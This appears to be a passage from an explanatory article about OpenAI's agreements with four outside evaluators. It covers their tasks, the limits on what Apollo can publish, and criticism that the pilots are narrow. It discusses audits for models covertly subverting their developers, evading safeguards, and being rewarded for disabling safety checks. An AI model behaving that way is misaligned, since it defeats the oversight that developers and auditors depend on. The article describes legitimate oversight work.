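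OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on AI policy.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Possible evidence about rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Training data, records of interventions in training, and rewards from training runs |
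| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model and samples of what it wrote during the run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Little, since the subject is tests of the trained model |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training | Signs of what the policy has learned, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

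Apollo's project is the closest thing to an outside audit of a commercial developer's rewards. Six of its researchers will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims. The first is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, also based on TechCrunch, the material they will examine includes results of reinforcement learning runs, along with the rewards and any available reasoning. Apollo could therefore look for tasks on which some attempts broke the rules and others didn't, and check which received the higher reward. OpenAI made a similar comparison to find the goblin signal.

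Apollo's four claims also resemble a *safety case*, an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, broken into claims that each need evidence. The other three claims are that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI says the outside assessments, which cover models during training and internal use, complement its own safety cases. Under this structure, a fault in the reward can count as evidence against the safety argument. If a grader had rewarded attempts that disabled a safety check, the first claim would fail, even if the finished model had behaved well in every test.

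Apollo's findings may be hard for others to verify. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the report, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. A reader could end up with a firm conclusion about a reward but no figures to check it against, much as Redwood did with the size of OpenAI's training run.

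Zvi welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The pilots are brief, the evaluators can't see OpenAI's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the pilots as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three have a personal dispute with the company, but the published terms support the main complaint. OpenAI itself notes that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

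For the tenants' association, the narrow assignments matter more than the limits on publication. An embedded evaluator with access to the reward model could run the dialect comparison in an afternoon, but the four agreements concern misaligned behaviour, safeguards and the tests for them. Under the announced terms, people outside the company also have no way to submit a question.
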